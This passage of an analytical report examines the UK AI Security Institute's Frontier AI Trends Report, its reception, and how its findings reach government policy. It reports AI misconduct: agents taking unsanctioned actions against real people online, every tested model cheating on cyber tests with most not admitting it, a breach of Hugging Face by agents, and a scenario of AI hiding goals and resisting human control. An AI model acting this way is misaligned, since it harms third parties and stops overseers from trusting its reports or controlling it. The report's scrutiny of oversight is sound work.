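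Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and de Zoete said that AISI had expected it to last much longer.

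The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result shows that the Trends Report's account of multi-stage attacks and its eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks are out of date, but it does not show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

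The government said in its press release that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", but that statement is also out of date. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* of August 2026 that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

Test scores can also mislead if models deliberately underperform or cheat. For the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for deliberate underperformance and found no model that had reasoned openly about doing it. The report did not discuss cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. In a later study of five models, AISI found that every one of them had cheated in its cyber tests and that only a minority owned up when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*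 (Constantin, 2026). This is a reason to check successful runs as well as failed ones, though it doesn't show that cheating inflated the 2025 results.

### Reception and objections

AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in the UK government's press release that the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the government's thinking on AI. Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on the speed of AI progress. The release also stated that the report was not an assessment of real-world risks.

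The trade association techUK summarised the findings for its members without criticism in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Journalists emphasised different findings. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* led with the safeguards, adding a sceptical "or so claims". Vallance's BBC article, *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, led with the survey and pointed out that the models were unnamed.

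No detailed critique by a named expert is publicly known. The main objections arise from the report's methods, and AISI anticipated most of them.

First, readers can't check results for models they can't identify. AISI replied that it wanted to show general trends, not to compare companies. That is a reasonable defence of the best-so-far lines, which would look the same with names attached. It is a weaker defence of the safeguard result, because what a comparison between two models means depends on who made them. AISI may also have wanted to protect its access to models. That access depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stressed. But AISI named the models in its July and December 2026 results, so it doesn't always have to keep them anonymous.

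Outsiders can't repeat the tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps secret. AISI said that publishing the details of high-risk tasks could help people misuse AI. Secrecy also has a scientific benefit, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. AISI has published some of its methods, including a paper on the self-replication tests and its software for running cyber evaluations. Other researchers can examine those parts of the approach, but they have to trust AISI on many of the scores.

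A third objection is that the tasks are artificial. AISI accepted in the report's appendix that success in a controlled test may not carry over to settings where cost, delays and integration with other systems matter. The objection weakens claims about present danger more than the claim that models are improving, because artificial tasks can still show change if they stay the same from year to year.

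The tests may also understate what models can do, because AISI often could not fine-tune the models (train them further for a task) and did not always give them the most computing time or the best tools. AISI measured part of this effect on its cyber tasks, where two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points.

AISI promised regular editions of the report, but it appears not to have published a second by the start of December 2026, when its website was still promoting the first. Its newer findings have appeared in separate posts, mostly on cyber capability. AISI has not published comparable updates on the biology, chemistry and self-replication trends, although the models it tested for them are now more than a year old.

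## How the work reaches policy, and what influence can be shown

Most of what the Strategic Awareness team tells officials stays inside government, whether it comes in a brief on a new model, a demonstration in a minister's office, or help with a draft policy. Outsiders see the work only when it reaches a published document, a debate in Parliament, or a letter that a minister decides to release.

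An AISI finding can be cited or used in planning without changing a decision. A minister may cite it to support a decision already made, and officials may test a policy against it and then leave the policy unchanged. Showing that a finding changed a decision is much harder than showing that it was cited or used, because it requires some idea of what the government would otherwise have done.

AISI's access to senior people is better documented than the effects of that access. Jade Leung no longer holds the two posts that linked AISI directly to the Prime Minister. When the Cabinet Office announced her move on 23 September 2026, it said that a new adviser on AI would follow "in due course". In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for an AI deal with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones, neither of which has an obvious connection with AISI's research on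 trends. While she held both posts, someone close to the Prime Minister knew what AISI had found, but that doesn't show which decisions the findings affected.

AISI also has a link to the cabinet through Narayan, a minister in the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for the institute. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had given him "a seat at the cabinet table".

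### A planning document for the whole government

The best-documented example of AISI's research reaching policy work is *AI Scenarios 2030*. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, produced it with AISI and the science department and published it on 15 June 2026. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wants departments to use the scenarios as "a shared baseline" when they plan for AI. Twelve departments, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in the project's workshops.

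GO-Science built the scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly shape the future of AI and are hard to predict:

- capability: how fast AI improves, and where it matches or exceeds people;
- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and how close open models come to closed ones;
- security: whether AI stays under control, and how far malicious actors exploit it;
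- adoption: how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it;
- labour displacement: whether AI mostly assists workers or replaces them;
- global cooperation: how far countries agree on rules for AI, and whether competition leads to conflict.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of each scale are plausible extremes for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. A scenario's scores can't be meaningfully added up, because a high score is good on some scales and bad on others. A 5 for security means that AI systems mostly act as intended, while a 5 for labour displacement means that they replace large numbers of workers.

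Six scales of five points allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. GO-Science had fewer to consider in 2023, when it made its first set of scenarios with help from more than 70 experts. It used only the two extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations. It checked every outcome against every other, discarded the combinations that made no sense, and was left with 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

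For the 2026 edition, GO-Science rewrote the evidence and separated labour displacement from adoption, because the number of people using AI doesn't determine what happens to jobs. It also added a scenario called Augmented Growth, which has new themes, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The final set of scenarios therefore partly reflects a judgement about what policymakers should consider.

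The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In Slow Burn, this leads to limited use and little disruption. In Open Frontier, open models almost catch up with closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

If progress continues at its current rate, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the Augmented Growth scenario, people stay involved in most work and the economy booms. In the Transformation Economy scenario, companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and much of the profit goes abroad.

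The last trajectory has a single scenario, Take-Off, in which AI that does AI research sets off rapid self-improvement. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. They have picked up hidden goals during training, including resisting human control, and their developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing competitors.

The scores for one scenario from each trajectory show how much else varies besides capability:

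| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Transformation Economy have the same security score, but unemployment reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy. A department that prepared only for AI systems that malfunction or are misused would not be prepared for that unemployment.

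GO-Science left out any action by the UK government, so that departments could test different policies against the same background. Every page carries a notice that the document is not government policy.

AISI's contribution is visible in two places. Luke Cargan of AISI was on the project team, though GO-Science does not state which part of the institute he came from. The evidence annex also cites the Strategic Awareness team's limitations paper to support the important claim that AGI could arrive before 2030 if developers can keep improving and scaling current techniques fast enough. The citation is a traceable link from the team's research to a cross-government planning document, though a small one, because GO-Science drew on a large literature and could probably have supported the claim without the paper.

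The annex also uses AISI's data on more than 1,000 public servers that connect AI systems to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new servers for financial work gave AI increasing autonomy, in some cases enough to transfer assets or make trades. GO-Science used this as evidence about adoption, which tests of a model's abilities cannot measure.

One trend in the document was already out of date when GO-Science published it. The annex gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks that AI can complete. The introduction gives METR's figures of about four minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, which implies a doubling time of about three months. At the seven-month rate, four minutes would have grown to only about 39. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain,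 but a department that based its plans on the annex would have expected far slower progress than the introduction describes.

### How the health department used the scenarios

GO-Science describes only one department's use of the scenarios in detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care. The department took high AI capability as given, reasoning that its strategic question was how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It then reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties for health. Global cooperation, for example, became partly a question of whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it.

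The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to put the system under more strain. It examined what each would mean for patients, staff, equity, and the health and care systems. It used interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others to test whether the scenarios were credible, and refined them using a thematic analysis of the transcripts. Since Augmented Growth was new in the 2026 edition, the department must have had the scenarios before they were published.

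A health service could also go wrong by reorganising itself around AI that turns out to be less reliable than expected. Because the department left out the two slow-progress scenarios, none of the three it chose tests for this risk. All three assume high capability, so the department didn't need AISI's evidence on the pace of progress to distinguish between them, although such evidence may have helped persuade it to make that assumption in the first place.

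*AI Futures deep dive*, a contract notice copied on the procurement site Stotles, shows that the department awarded the consultancy Frazer-Nash £50,000 to identify gaps in the health system's readiness and define "2-3 actions". The exercise in GO-Science's case study has the same name, so the two are probably the same project. The notice and the case study are good evidence of use in planning, but neither records what the actions were or whether the department changed any plan as a result.

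### Promises, speeches and answers in Parliament

In its factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), the UK government made a broader promise that the Trends Report would "inform policy decisions" and guide work with AI developers. It also said that AISI's test results already fed into day-to-day dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries. The promise is hard to check because the government didn't name any decision the report was meant to inform.

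Ministers often mention AISI. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told peers that AISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release and used it "to identify risks in advance". This is a claim about the use of test results, but the minister made it while defending the government's record on security in general. In another Lords exchange, also reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister cited AISI's tests for self-replication and deception as evidence of a proactive approach to advanced AI.

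A third exchange comes closer to citing a trend. According to Westminster Brief, a peer asked what superintelligent AI might do to the economy and the labour market, and the minister cited what AISI had reported. The minister had already told the House that AISI publishes its findings "so that we can all take account of them". The exchange shows that ministers use AISI's work to answer questions, but not what they did with it afterwards.

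Other answers refer to AISI as an institution. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked how adequate the government considered current risk modelling for frontier AI. Narayan's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's purpose and its work with the national security community. In the Commons, an MP suggested that voluntary commitments made through AISI were not enough. According to a transcript on Westminster Brief, the minister responded by listing existing regulation, new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and AISI's international standing. He presented the Act and AISI's work as separate achievements, so the exchange is not evidence that AISI's findings led to the new powers.

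In his October speech, Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also gave AISI a significant role in shaping a common understanding of technical standards, and said that the government would publish its first priorities that afternoon. Giving AISI this role is a sign that ministers trust its expertise, but the decision was not based on one of its trends.

AISI's findings on cyber security are consistent with official advice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, has warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that warning without linking it to AISI. The government's factsheet says the two bodies work closely together, so AISI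 may well have contributed. But the NCSC has its own information about attacks and could have reached the same view independently.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

The clearest public case of AISI's advice reaching the top of government is a four-page letter that the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026. The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and that afternoon he published the whole letter.

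The directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They said the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Recursive self-improvement drives the Take-Off scenario, to which AISI and its partners had attached no probability five months earlier.

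The Straits Times reported that Burnham told the MPs the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and said the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, made human control of AI the core principle.

This policy began before the letter. Narayan had announced in October that AI would be a central focus of the G20 presidency, and Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. Liam Byrne, the MP whose question prompted the reading, had also published a report on AI safety with his committee a fortnight earlier. Byrne (2026) says in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the report contained many of the principles Burnham adopted.

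The timing suggests that Burnham's office wanted an up-to-date technical assessment for a hearing at which he already planned to talk about AI. The letter may still have made his message more urgent, since he could hardly have spoken of a tipping point if AISI had told him that the risks were stable. The record includes a prominent citation, but no evidence that the letter changed any of his decisions. There is also no basis in the record for crediting Strategic Awareness in particular, since the directors signed the letter and named no team.

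### Whether the government needs more

Some critics think the government needs a broader source of warning than it has. In April 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, called for a standing AI assessment function for national security that draws on several disciplines. CETaS argued that future breakthroughs are unlikely to come from larger models alone (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). It identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs and new kinds of hardware, and expected the gains to come from combining them.

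This argument is relevant to the Strategic Awareness team because its limitations paper relied mostly on experts who expected scaling to be enough. If CETaS is right, the government could follow task lengths and benchmark scores closely and still be surprised by a new technique. A standing body could watch for such techniques and combine technical evidence with intelligence about other countries' programmes.

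Much of the work CETaS proposes for a new body already seems to be AISI's job. The Strategic Awareness team has advertised for people with knowledge of geopolitics, non-Western AI and national security indicators. A new body might also compete with AISI for a small pool of experts. CETaS's case is strongest if the team is too small, or too busy with rapid briefs, to follow 15 lines of research at once. The government now also has an AI Taskforce, but the Cabinet Office has described Leung's part in it as strategic advice on safety and security, which is narrower than continuous assessment of the whole field.

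Others question whether good information is enough without the power to act on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what companies had to report after such incidents. AISI is awkwardly placed in this debate because it relies on companies' cooperation for early access to their models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

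Secrecy makes it difficult to judge how well the present arrangement works. Some of it is justified, because officials may want frank advice on unfinished policies, companies share unreleased models in confidence, and details of dangerous capabilities could help attackers. Even large influence through these channels would leave few traces. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a given brief changed a decision, and that real influence stays out of public view nine times in ten. Finding no trace should then lower the observer's estimate only to about 47%.

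The same reasoning does not support the claim that AISI has great influence behind the scenes. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the advice was right or whether ministers ignored it. The published advice is a skewed sample, because ministers choose what to quote and are more likely to pick passages that support what they already want to do. A warning that contradicted government policy would probably have stayed private.

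AISI could let outsiders check more without publishing sensitive material. It could release forecasts after a delay, along with what happened, and departments could report what they changed after a planning exercise. Burnham released the November letter, a frank assessment of the risk of losing control of AI, one day after receiving it, which shows that at least some of AISI's advice is safe to publish almost at once.
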